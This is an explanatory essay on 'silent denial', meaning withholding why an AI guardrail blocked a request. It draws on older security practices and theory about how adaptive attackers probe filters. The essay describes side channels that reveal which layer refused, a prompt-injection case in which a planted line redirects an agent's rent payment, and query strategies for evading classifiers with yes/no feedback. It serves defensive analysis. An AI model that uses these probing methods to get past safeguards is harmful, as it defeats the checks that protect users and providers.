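# Silent denial as a defence against adaptive attackers

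## What silent denial is and what a refusal tells an attacker

Silent denial means blocking a request without revealing that a safeguard acted or which rule it applied. Operators of mail services and other computer systems used it long before language models existed. Providers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do the same when a safety filter stops a request, by sending a short stock reply, or none, and giving no reason. This is meant to make it harder for attackers to improve their next attempt, because they cannot tell why the last one failed. A stock reply still reveals that the attempt failed, so how well silent denial works depends on how much an attacker can do with that fact alone.

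### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the three layers that typically handle such a question: an input filter that screens requests, a model trained to decline harmful ones, and an output filter that checks the reply before the user sees it. The two filters are guardrails, which are separate programs that inspect what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it.

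*SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a design for small language models in which an input filter checks each request before the model receives it. The filter compares the request with a list of harmless patterns and admits it if it matches one. If nothing matches, either a rule for known harmful wordings or a classifier for manipulative prompts can reject the request. A rejected request never reaches the model, and the system records internally which policy triggered the rejection. The provider therefore has the reason on record from the moment of the block and can choose whether to include it in the reply.

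*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier that supplies only a safety signal. The application using it can then allow the prompt, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer.

If the question about cleaners gets through, the model may still write a refusal, which is called a model refusal. If the model answers, the output filter can still withhold the answer. Guardrails tend to refuse more crudely than models do. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates the refusals a guardrail produces from those the model would have produced anyway. In its experiments, the guardrail returns one fixed sentence without querying the model.

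Developers often back up these layers by monitoring whole accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for the company's Astra model, including trained refusals, classifiers, offline misuse detection and a stricter boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The same question can therefore get an answer on one account and a refusal on another. OpenAI also warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

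Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a rate limit, a length limit or a server outage. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter meant to keep confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants. The filter is designed to block a prompt on any error, whether the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns something unreadable or cannot be reached. A block may therefore mean only that a network connection dropped.

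A request can therefore end without an answer in at least six ways:

- a block by the input filter
- a model refusal
- a block by the output filter
- a restriction on the account
- a usage or length limit
- a technical fault

From here on, "unanswered request" means a request that gets no substantive answer for some reason other than a guardrail block. Silent denial means trying to make guardrail blocks look like unanswered requests.

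Refusals do not all look alike by default. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested a set of defences and counted a request as blocked if the server returned a fixed refusal sentence with status code 200 (success), or returned code 403 (forbidden) or 429 (too many requests). Anyone who can read the status code can tell some of these refusals apart. The code is a side channel, an unintended source of information, and so are the length of a reply and the time it takes.

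Filters also block some harmless requests (false positives), such as the safety question about cleaners, and let some harmful ones through (false negatives). *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the share of requests a filter blocks gives no error rate until someone has established which of those requests were harmful.

### Five ways to respond to a blocked request

Once a guardrail flags a request, the provider can reply or send nothing back. The table lists five possible responses and what the attacker and the provider can each learn from a single one.

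| Response | What the attacker learns | What an honest user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal: the reply names the rule or the problem | The attempt failed, and this is the obstacle to get around | A safeguard stopped the request, and this is what to change or contest |
| Uniform refusal: one fixed reply to every request that gets no answer, whatever the reason | The attempt failed | No answer is coming; whether to rephrase, wait or complain is unclear |
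| No reply at all | The attempt failed, once the wait has grown long enough | Possibly nothing; the request may have got lost, so the natural step is to resend it |
| Silent degradation: a worse answer than the system could give, without notice | Perhaps nothing at first, since a poor answer can pass for the model's own limit | Nothing, and the user may rely on the poor answer |
| Misdirection: harmless text that looks like a success | A false success, until someone checks the content | A misleading answer, if the block was a false positive |

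*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between explained and uniform refusals with a rent payment. A user asks an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the monthly transfer. The notice announces a rise of 100 euros, but an attacker has planted a line in it that redirects the rent to a stranger's account. The agent prepares a payment to the stranger and the guardrail stops it. If the message is only "This request can't be completed as-is", the attacker learns nothing except that the payment failed, but the agent gives up without correcting the rent. If the message explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent knows what to look for, but the attacker also learns which records to forge.

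Some explanations are better than others, though, and those covered by the table's first row disclose quite different amounts of information. Man and colleagues propose a message that restates what the user authorised, in this case a change to the amount but not the recipient. An honest agent can use that to correct the payment, and the message doesn't give an attacker any condition that a false claim could satisfy.

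The row for uniform refusals also needs a caution, because a fixed sentence is uniform only if every other failure produces it too. Man and colleagues mention that Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's commercial filter, returns a fixed text that the operator writes. If the model declines in its own words and the server reports its faults by code, the fixed text shows that the guardrail blocked the request. The analysis in *0%, 45%, or 99%* relies on this, identifying guardrail blocks by an exact match with the fixed text.

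The methods in the last two rows differ from the others because they are meant to hide the failure itself. Silent degradation gives the user something that resembles an ordinary answer. (If a provider passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user, that is a visible fallback.) Misdirection fabricates a success. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) suggested that a defender might send an attacker fraudulent feedback, and *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) develops the idea for language models. The 2026 analysis applies where checking a result is slow, costly or limited. It does not cover an attacker who can easily verify every attempt, for instance by looking at whether money has moved.

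### Hiding the cause and hiding the failure

A reply to a blocked request can reveal that the attempt failed, and also why or at which layer. Man and colleagues capture this distinction by writing a guardrail's output as a pair (*d*, *m*), where *d* is the decision to approve or reject and *m* is the message that goes with a rejection. A silent guardrail leaves *m* empty or always uses the same string. The attacker still learns *d*, because they can see whether they got the action or text they wanted.

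For example, a spam sender wants to advertise watches to a mail service's customers and has opened a mailbox there for testing. Whenever the service fails to deliver a message, it returns the same line, "This message could not be delivered", whether its filter blocked the message, the mailbox was full or the address contained a typo. The sender tries four wordings of the advertisement on the test mailbox. Three come back with that line and one arrives.

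The stock line reveals nothing about the filter's rules. A single failure might even mean that the mailbox was full, although a second try would settle most doubts. But the sender now has a wording that works and can send it to everyone else. A patient sender can also learn part of the cause. If two messages differ in a single word and only one of them arrives, that word probably mattered. Dropping the stock line would change little, because the sender could still see from an empty inbox that the message hadn't arrived.

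A feedback signal is anything in a reply, including its timing, from which an attacker can tell how an attempt went. A system becomes an oracle when its replies, taken together, reveal something its owner meant to keep secret. Here the secret is the boundary between what the filter stops and what it lets through, and each test message reveals which side of the boundary one wording falls on. Barreno and colleagues use "oracle" in this sense, and they use "probing" for attacks that query a classifier to learn how it classifies inputs. They list the usual countermeasures against spam, which include removing bounce messages and remotely loaded images, both of which let a sender find out what happened to a message. They consider it impossible to close every such channel and claim only that closing some makes more work for the attacker.

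### Refining an attempt and repeating it

An adaptive attacker uses the system's earlier replies to choose the next attempt. A sender who works through a prepared list of wordings is not adaptive, however long the list, because the replies don't affect which wording comes next.

Silent denial does not reduce a non-adaptive attacker's chance of success, because that attacker does not use the content of refusals. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 64 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent and *n* is 50. A less informative refusal changes neither *p* nor *n*. A better filter would lower *p*, and a usage limit or the closure of the account would lower *n*.

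An adaptive attacker tries to raise *p* from one attempt to the next. Man and colleagues write that an explanation lets such an attacker "reroute rather than resample blindly". At best, withholding feedback pushes the attacker back towards blind resampling, so the benefit of silent denial is limited to the difference in success rates between adaptive and blind attackers. That difference is small where repetition alone succeeds often enough.

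Much of this work is now automatic. Soosahabi and Namsani describe attacks in which one model writes the attempts and another, the attacker's judge, scores the replies. The scores determine which attempts a person will check by hand and which will guide the next round. In their model of the conventional defence, which detects and blocks, they assume that the judge always recognises a refusal because refusals are so predictable. A uniform refusal hides the cause of a failure by giving every failure the same wording, but this also makes the failure about as easy to recognise as it could be.

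### The case for silent denial and the case against it

Attackers need to know which defence stopped them because getting past a guardrail and overcoming a model's training can take quite different techniques, as Hackett and Garraghan observe in *Behind the Refusal* (2026). If silent denial hides this, they may waste effort on the wrong defence. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that providers keep response times and formats consistent across all types of rejection. Providers seem to lose nothing by withholding the reason for a refusal, since they still have it in their own records. Silent denial may also help other defences. Barreno and colleagues note that a spammer who tests many variants risks standing out, and every extra attempt that silent denial forces on an attacker gives account-level monitoring another chance to detect them. If this is right, silent denial can be worth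 having even though it leaks some information, provided that it slows attackers enough for another defence to catch them.

One objection is that silent denial withholds the less useful part of the information and harms honest users. According to *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), a filter that refuses early and accurately acts as a verifier for the attacker, who learns from each refusal which attempts to abandon. If so, a one-line refusal serves that purpose as well as a detailed one. An attacker who knows enough about a classifier's training may even find its weak spots without probing it, as Barreno and colleagues point out. Meanwhile, the user who asked about household cleaners cannot tell whether to rephrase the question, try again tomorrow or complain. A user who mistakes a block for an outage has no reason to report it, so the provider loses one way of discovering false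 positives.

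## How older computer systems refuse without giving a reason

Designers of login pages, web servers, firewalls and mail systems have written plenty of guidance on silent refusals but published few measurements, so it is easier to explain how these refusals work than to count the attacks they stopped. They work well only when the attacker has no other way to find out what the refusal leaves out. Otherwise, silence at most delays the attacker.

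### One message for every failed login

A login can fail because no account has that name or because the password is wrong. Many sites report both with a single message, such as "Invalid user ID or password". OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from a non-profit security organisation, recommends this and advises using the same message for locked or disabled accounts. The purpose is to keep strangers from finding out which accounts exist.

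If a site gives different messages for an unknown name and a wrong password, an attacker can find the name first and then the password. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, points out that separate messages make it easier to obtain half of the login details. Suppose a site has one account, and an attacker has a list of 1,000 possible names and a list of 1,000 possible passwords, each containing the right one. With separate messages, the attacker needs at most 1,000 attempts to find the name and another 1,000 to find the password. If the site gives the same message for both errors, the attacker may have to try all million combinations.

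In both cases the attacker knows that each attempt failed. The single message still helps the defender a great deal, because it leaves out the reason for the failure, which is the useful information and which the attacker can't easily get elsewhere. This is probably the best precedent for silent denial.

A generic login error hides which accounts exist only if the rest of the site hides this too. OWASP therefore recommends that the password-recovery page give the same reply whether or not an email address is registered, and that the registration page not reveal that a name is taken. Differences in status codes or response times can also show whether an account exists.

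Some attackers hardly need to know whether a username exists. In credential stuffing, they try pairs of names and passwords stolen from another site. In password spraying, they try one weak password on many accounts, and using a single error message for all failed logins only makes them waste attempts on names that don't exist. OWASP recommends other measures against these attacks, including limits on attempts, temporary lockouts and a second proof of identity. It adds that limits on repeated guessing also keep attackers from testing names on a large scale, which the single message is meant to prevent.

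When a login error doesn't say which field was wrong, people who mistyped their email address may keep retrying the password. OWASP acknowledges that confused users may give up on a site, and suggests that developers decide whether to use generic errors based on how critical the application is. If users need a specific message, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) can provide some of the protection instead.

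WordPress, the blogging software, was more helpful to users and reported unknown names and wrong passwords separately. A user called d0rkpress reported this as a defect in *Security problem*, citing OWASP's advice, and the project closed the report as a duplicate. The separate messages do less harm if the names are already public. A vaguer message protects very little on a blog that prints its authors' login names above their posts.

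### Reporting a forbidden page as missing

A web server that refuses to show a page normally returns the status code 403, "Forbidden". If the page doesn't exist, it returns 404, "Not Found". A 403 therefore confirms that the page exists. *403 Forbidden*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, notes that site owners can send 404 instead to avoid acknowledging that a page exists.

The current web standard, RFC 9110, allows a server to hide a forbidden page by returning a 404, as *The Oracle Problem* recounts. Ben Nadel's *Handling Forbidden RESTful Requests* quotes an earlier version of the standard that already allowed a server to use 404 if it did not want to give its reason for refusing.

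*The Oracle Problem* uses GitHub, a service that stores software projects, as its example. If someone requests a private project without the right credentials, GitHub returns a 404 error, the same response it gives when a project doesn't exist. So a competitor who guesses the name of an unreleased product can't confirm the guess by looking for a project with that name.

Returning a 404 for a forbidden page comes closer to full silent denial than the login message does. Mistyped addresses and outdated links constantly produce genuine 404s, so the forbidden page is hard to pick out among them. The visitor knows that the request failed, but only the reason needs to stay hidden. An outsider also has no other way to check whether the page exists, unless a colleague, a link or another part of the site mentions the project.

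Returning 404 (not found) in place of a refusal also misleads people who ought to have access. A new employee whose invitation hasn't gone through may look for a typing error instead of asking for permission. API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series* sensibly proposes that the server return 403 (forbidden) when the person making the request can do something about the refusal. In its example, Emma tampers with a phone company's application to request John's call records. She should get a 404, because she has no business knowing that the records exist and could do nothing legitimate about the refusal.

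### Dropping network traffic without a reply

A firewall controls which traffic may reach a computer. It can block a connection by rejecting it, which sends back an error, or by dropping it, which sends nothing. Attackers scan a computer's ports, the numbered channels on which its services listen, to find a way in, so the choice between rejecting and dropping affects what they learn.

Benie's *drop vs reject* argues that dropping connection attempts hides nothing from an attacker. An open port accepts the connection under either policy. A blocked port returns an error if the firewall rejects and leaves the scanner waiting if it drops, so the attacker can tell open ports from blocked ones either way. With a limit of five seconds per attempt, even a crude scanner gets through the 1,023 reserved ports in about an hour and a half, and the attacker can do other things while it runs.

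Sources disagree about how much silence delays better scanning tools. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, the manual for a widely used scanner, says that the program has to resend a probe several times when it gets no reply, in case the probe was lost to network congestion, and that this slows the scan dramatically. Benie maintains that specialist scanners are quick whichever policy the firewall follows. Neither source gives timings for such a scanner, so they don't establish how long the delay is, but both describe a scan that eventually finishes.

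Benie's argument applies to TCP, the protocol behind most web and mail traffic, in which an open port always replies to a request to connect. UDP is a simpler protocol without that opening exchange, and an open UDP port may not reply. A scanner therefore has to assume that a UDP port is open unless it receives an error showing that the port is closed. If the firewall sends no errors, open and blocked ports look alike, and Nmap can only report them as "open|filtered". SANS Internet Storm Center's *Silent Drop vs Reject Firewall rules* gives this as a reason to drop packets silently. Doing so hides a good deal about UDP ports but little about TCP ports, because an attacker can see directly when a TCP connection succeeds.

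Silence can even reveal information to an attacker. On a Tor Project mailing list in 2013, Jeroen Massar argued that dropping a probe reveals a firewall and suggests that there are services behind it, whereas rejecting it in the right form makes the port look merely closed. Another participant objected that the packets a computer sends back can help an attacker identify its operating system. A refusal blends in only if it matches the response the attacker would have got with no safeguard in place, so silence is noticeable where unused ports normally return an error.

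Dropping traffic silently also has benefits unrelated to secrecy. Attackers sometimes forge the return address on their traffic so that other people's firewalls bombard a victim with error messages, and a firewall that sends no replies can't be used this way. Sean Taylor, a correspondent of Benie's, added that replying to a flood of hostile traffic can overload a slow outgoing connection. A language-model provider gains no comparable benefit from withholding short refusals.

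Silently dropping connections makes honest users wait. In Benie's test on Linux, an application's connection attempt failed after 0.01 seconds when rejected and after 189 seconds when dropped. Gillett (2003), an administrator who otherwise drops traffic, described in *Iptables Clues and Advices* how he made an exception to avoid such delays. When his users collected their mail, many of the outside servers tried to connect back to an identification service on his network. If his firewall dropped that connection, the server waited, then retried twice, waiting each time, before any mail arrived. If the firewall rejected it, the download began much sooner.

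In the SANS post, Swa Frantzen and Johannes Ullrich suggest treating traffic differently according to where it comes from. Frantzen tries to drop traffic on the hostile side of a firewall and reject it on the friendly side. Ullrich favours rejections inside an organisation because they make faults easier to trace, and because blocked connections there come more often from mistakes than from malice. This keeps most of the benefit of silence with far fewer of the drawbacks, but it depends on knowing in advance who is friendly. A firewall can usually judge that by which cable the traffic came in on, while the operator of a public chatbot has much less evidence.

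### Discarding mail without telling the sender

A mail server that doesn't want a message can refuse it while the sending server is still connected, and the sending server can then tell its user. It can also accept the message and later send back a failure notice, called a bounce. Or it can accept the message and throw it away.

Discarding a message hides more than a uniform refusal does. The receiving server has already confirmed that it took the message, so a blocked message looks to the sender like a delivered one. This is closer to misdirection than to any of the practices above.

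*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), which specifies how mail servers exchange messages, treats that confirmation as a promise to deliver the message or report the failure. In Section 6.2, Klensin acknowledges that the volume of unwanted mail may make this impractical and that operators may in practice drop messages without notice. But he calls silent dropping "extremely dangerous" and warns that misuse could undermine confidence in mail altogether. He says operators should consider it only when they are very confident that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate.

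The standard's concession on silent dropping was made as much because of bystanders as because of attackers. In the ietf-smtp mailing list's *rfc2821bis-03 Issue 25* (2007), a discussion held during the drafting, Klensin wrote that the standard could not make silent dropping permissible. Another contributor was also nervous about it, but described the usual practice with worms, programs that spread by mailing copies of themselves. Internet providers deleted these messages because they could not responsibly deliver them to unsuspecting customers, and a bounce would have gone to the sender's address, which is often forged, so it could reach someone uninvolved.

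Discarding does little against a spammer who keeps a test mailbox at the recipient's provider, like the one who advertised watches, because the spammer can check whether messages arrive. An honest sender has no reason to keep one, and may conclude after a week without a reply that the recipient is ignoring them. Discarding therefore leaves the honest sender less informed than the attacker, which is the reverse of what a defender wants.

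Network operators were already debating how often this happens to honest senders in 2006, in the NANOG mailing list discussion *Spam filtering bcps*. One participant argued that every spam filter makes mistakes, so senders should be told when a message is blocked. The other was willing to accept an error rate below one in a million, but was also considering a quarantine where recipients could look through suspected spam. A quarantine seems better, because a spammer can learn nothing more from it than from a test mailbox, and the recipient has a chance to notice the mistake.

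Mail servers can also conceal whether an address exists. The VRFY command lets a sender ask, and many operators disable it because spammers use such commands to collect addresses. Klensin requires a server that has disabled VRFY to return a code that can't be mistaken for a yes or a no, so the server may not simply reply that every address is invalid. The mail standard therefore lets a server decline to answer but not give a false answer, whereas the web standard lets a server report an existing page as not found. Klensin doubts that disabling VRFY achieves much in many cases, since a sender can often learn the same thing by starting to send a message to the address and watching the response.

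More recent guidance favours explaining ordinary delivery failures. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, draft of August 2026) recommends that receiving servers support detailed error codes, because these help senders find out exactly why a message failed and explain the failure more clearly to their users.

### Shadow banning

A shadow ban hides a user's posts from other people while leaving them visible to the user. The platform sends no notice, and posting seems to work as before. Of these precedents, shadow banning is the closest to a guardrail facing an adaptive attacker, because the user can notice the restriction, try a different approach and return under a new name.

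Platforms have mostly justified shadow banning as a measure against spam. A spammer who learns of a ban can open another account within minutes, while one who doesn't know may keep posting to nobody. Reddit long used shadow bans against both spammers and ordinary users who broke its rules. In November 2015 it introduced suspensions that notify the user, and said these would replace shadow bans for the great majority of real people. In July 2018 Twitter denied that it shadow-banned anyone, in the sense of making posts impossible for anyone but their author to find. But it acknowledged ranking posts lower when it judged that the account was acting in bad faith.

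A spammer can easily check for a full shadow ban by looking for the post from a second account or in a browser that isn't logged in. On Reddit, a shadow-banned user's profile appears to other people as a missing page, so one visit is enough. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts can automate the check and replace each banned account. If the check runs every hour, hiding the ban delays the replacement by at most an hour.

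Lower ranking is harder to detect, because the posts still appear, only less prominently or to fewer people. A restricted post looks much like an unpopular one, so the spammer has to compare the reach of several accounts over time. Ordinary users can't easily tell the difference either. Some will blame a hidden restriction for a post that nobody liked, and others will never appeal a mistaken restriction. European Union law, however, now obliges platforms to give reasons for many such decisions.

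### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it whenever they like. Engineers have since applied the principle to security in general, and it is the usual argument against "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works.

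Some silent refusals still work when the policy behind them is public. A site can announce that all failed logins get the same message without weakening that defence, and GitHub openly documents its use of 404 without weakening its own. Both defences conceal a particular fact, such as the name of an account or a project. That name serves as a key, though a weak one, because people choose names that others can guess and seldom change them.

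Discarding mail without notice protects a spam filter's rules, which are part of its design. If a sender who knew the rules could write around them, the filter was already relying on secrecy, and the silence only makes the rules take longer to work out. Klensin reports a similar debate about whether mail servers should announce which software they run. Those in favour argue that it is far better to secure a server than to hope that hiding its identity will conceal known weaknesses. Klensin asks operators to weigh the choice with that argument in mind.

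Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should not depend on secrecy, but can still withhold some information to gain time. A firewall that stretches a scan to an hour and a half helps only if an administrator notices the scan and blocks its source.

A language-model guardrail is more like a spam filter than a login page, because the secret is which requests the filter blocks. The provider could announce that every unanswered request gets the same reply without weakening the defence. But attackers can still probe the filter by sending it requests, and they don't need a test mailbox as spammers do, because the replies come directly to them.

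Hiding which layer refused is more like the single login message, since it may keep an attacker from working on the filter and the model one at a time. Some attackers will also lack the training to tell a working set of instructions from a useless one. They are in roughly the position of a scanner waiting on a silent UDP port, and they learn very little from a reply that looks like success.

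## What theory says one bit of feedback is worth

In information theory, one bit is the amount revealed by the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a system can send *m* distinguishable kinds of reply, a single reply carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) bits. An attacker who could distinguish six kinds of failure from each other and from an answer would get up to log<sub>2</sub>(7), or about 2.8 bits, from each attempt. If every failure gets the same refusal, the only kinds of reply are "refused" and "answered", so each attempt reveals at most one bit.

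Most refusals carry far less than that, because the attacker expects them. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the reply carries on average

−*p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

When 1 attempt in 100 gets through, this comes to about 0.08 bits. The attacker learns about 0.01 bits from a refusal and 6.6 bits from a success.

Small amounts of information add up, though. Picking out one possibility from a million takes about 20 bits, so 20 yes/no questions are enough if each one halves the remaining possibilities. At 0.08 bits per reply, the same search takes about 250 questions. An attacker therefore needs far fewer attempts if they choose ones whose outcome is hard to predict.

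In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested whether attacks on language models take fewer attempts when replies reveal more. They tried to make seven models disclose hidden instructions, produce harmful answers or reproduce text they had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the text of the replies needed about 1,000 attempts. Those who also saw the model's numerical scores for candidate words needed about 100, and those who saw its full written reasoning needed a few dozen. For adaptive attackers, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of attempts. Non-adaptive attackers needed far more attempts and did not show this pattern.

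Kaneko and Baldwin also present this relation as a proven minimum. For an attacker who accepts an error rate of *ε*, the minimum number of queries is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) divided by the bits per reply. This minimum doesn't hold in every case. If the secret is a single yes/no fact and the reply reveals it without error, each reply carries one bit and the attacker is certain after one query, but the formula gives a minimum of about ten for an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The inverse relation is better treated as a pattern in their measurements. They also varied what the attacker saw alongside the reply but not the wording of refusals, so their figures don't show how much more an explained refusal reveals than a uniform one.

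### Two filters in a row

Hiding the cause of a failure can force an attacker to make many more tries when there are several layers to get past. Suppose a provider runs two filters, and each lets through 1 in 100 variants of a harmful request. If the refusal shows which filter acted, the attacker can search for a variant that passes the first filter, which takes 100 tries on average. The attacker then keeps the part that worked and varies the rest until the second filter lets it through, which takes about another 100 tries, for a total of about 200.

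With a uniform refusal, the attacker sees only whether a variant passed both filters. Only 1 variant in 10,000 passes both, so the expected number of tries is 10,000. The arithmetic is the same as for the single login message, with filters in place of the name and password.

The attacker needs about the same amount of information in both cases. In the first, 200 replies carry about 0.08 bits each, or 16 bits in all. In the second, 10,000 replies carry about 0.0015 bits each, or 15 bits in all. The uniform refusal slows the attack because each reply carries so little information.

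How much silent denial slows an attacker depends on how many filters there are and how strict they are. If two filters each let through 1 variant in 10, the attacker needs 20 attempts when told which filter blocked each one and 100 when not, so hiding the cause multiplies the work by five. If each lets through 1 in 100, it multiplies the work by fifty. With three filters that strict, the totals are 300 and one million. Silent denial therefore helps most when a provider already has several strict filters, and does little to make up for weak ones.

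The example assumes that the filters' errors are independent, but two filters trained on similar data may well miss similar requests. In the extreme case, everything that passes the first also passes the second, and the attacker needs 100 tries whether or not the refusal names the filter. If half the variants that pass the first filter also pass the second, the attacker needs about 200 tries when the refusal doesn't name the filter and just over 100 when it does. Dependence can also help the defender. For instance, if the second filter is more likely to block wordings that get past the first, fewer than 1 in 10,000 variants may pass both.

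The example also assumes that the attacker keeps the progress made on the first filter while working on the second. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated the value of partial progress with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One man's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. The other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long as the second to finish a watch.

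An attacker can save a copy of a promising text, so an interruption costs nothing. The danger is that a change meant for the second filter will make the text fail the first. Let *r* be the share of changes that leave the first success intact. The second stage then takes 100/*r* tries instead of 100, and the whole attack takes 100 + 100/*r*:

| Share of changes that keep the first success | Expected tries when the refusal names the filter |
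|---|---|
| All | 200 |
| 1 in 2 | 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,100 |

In the last row, knowing which filter acted doesn't help the attacker, because every change means starting again. Where real guardrails fall in this table has to be measured. An attacker may also have a private copy of one filter. They can then find a way past that filter unobserved and need only about 100 tries against the live system, however little its refusals reveal.

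### Evading a classifier with yes/no answers

So far the attacker has drawn variants at random. Research on spam filters shows what an attacker can do by choosing each test carefully, even when the only reply is "blocked" or "allowed".

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and who can test any other message. The attacker has an ideal message in mind, such as the most persuasive advertisement for a watch. Every change to the ideal makes the message less useful to the attacker, and deleting the word "watch" probably does more harm than deleting "elegant". The attacker wants to find a message that the filter allows and that is almost as useful as the best allowed message.

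Their main results concern linear classifiers. These give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time worked this way, with the presence of particular words as the features. Lowd and Meek proved two things about them:

- If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest cost.
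- If each feature is either present or absent and every change costs the same, the attacker can find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

In both cases the number of tests grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With numerical features, the attacker repeatedly halves the distance between a blocked message and an allowed one. The filter's boundary lies somewhere between the two, and a test at the midpoint shows which half contains it. Ten such tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Each reply carries close to a full bit because the attacker chooses a test that is about as likely to be blocked as allowed.

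This doesn't work against every filter. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that allows exactly two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who knows the less desirable of the two can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many messages. Almost every test comes back "blocked", as the attacker expected, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it.

Polynomial growth can still mean a lot of tests. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by users, then simulated 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000 across the combinations, and the longest attack took about 6.5 million. In 16 per cent of the runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's verdict.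 More than half of the remaining attacks ended within 17 per cent of the lowest possible cost.

The two researchers designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say an attacker who knew more about spam could use far fewer tests. Even so, 9,000 test messages are a lot to send from one account without anyone noticing.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters for which either the blocked messages or the allowed ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. These filters include linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything beyond a certain distance from normal behaviour.

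The number of tests depends heavily on whether the blocked set or the allowed set is convex. Let *D* be the number of features and *L* the number of halving steps needed for the desired precision. If the blocked set is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the best method of Nelson and colleagues needs on the order of *L* + √*L* × *D* tests. They also proved that any method needs at least *D* or *L* tests, whichever is larger, to guarantee success.

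For example, an attacker might want to come within 10 per cent of the lowest cost against a filter with 1,000 features. If the attacker's first upper and lower estimates of that cost differ by a factor of 1,000, *L* is 7. The attacker then needs at least 1,000 tests in the worst case, and even the simplest method in the paper needs at most 14,000.

If the allowed set is convex instead, the paper gives a randomised method whose number of tests grows roughly as *D*<sup>5</sup>. This growth is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it means about 10<sup>15</sup> tests, more than anyone could send. Under some other measures of cost, such as straight-line distance, the number of tests can grow exponentially.

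Nelson and colleagues also showed that an attacker needs to find only one gap that is easy to exploit. Mapping the filter's whole boundary is unnecessary, and for convex sets in general it would take exponentially many tests. A provider can therefore keep nearly all of its boundary secret and still let a harmful request through.

These theorems apply only loosely to language model guardrails. They assume that the filter never changes and always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the attacker knows which features it uses and can test any combination of them. Outsiders usually don't know the internal features of a neural network guardrail, and a point halfway between two sentences in its feature space may not correspond to any sentence. Neither paper gives a reason to think that the set of inputs such a guardrail blocks, or the set it allows, is convex. Lowd and Meek left open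 how well their approach would work against noisy filters or frequently retrained ones.

The theorems rule out the general claim that a filter is safe to probe as long as it doesn't explain its decisions. For whole families of classifiers, an attacker can find a way past using only yes-or-no answers. But the theorems don't establish how many attempts a particular guardrail will withstand.

Account-level monitoring might catch such a search. Nelson and colleagues point out that their tests start from the message the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intentions fairly easy to infer. They ignored stealth so that they could study the best possible attack.

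### Hiding real successes among false ones

Soosahabi and Namsani analyse a defence that makes even the single bit unreliable. Their model compares ordinary blocking with misdirection, and it has five quantities:

- *b*<sub>D</sub> is the defence's miss rate, the share of harmful replies that it lets through.
- *b*<sub>A</sub> is the miss rate of the attacker's judge, the share of real successes that it overlooks.
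- *g* is the share of misdirecting replies that the judge mistakes for successes.
- *N* is the number of automated attempts in a round.
- *K* is the number of promising replies that the attacker can check by hand in that round.

The round succeeds if at least one of the checked replies is truly harmful. The model assumes the worst case for the defender, in which every attempt would get a harmful reply if nothing stopped it. It also assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on the defence's errors.

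Under blocking, an attempt succeeds if the defence misses it and the judge recognises the result. The probability of both is *b*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>A</sub>). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *b*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>A</sub>))<sup>*N*</sup>.

*K* doesn't appear here because this is the worst case, in which the judge never mistakes a refusal for a success. Everything the judge selects is then a real success, so one check is enough.

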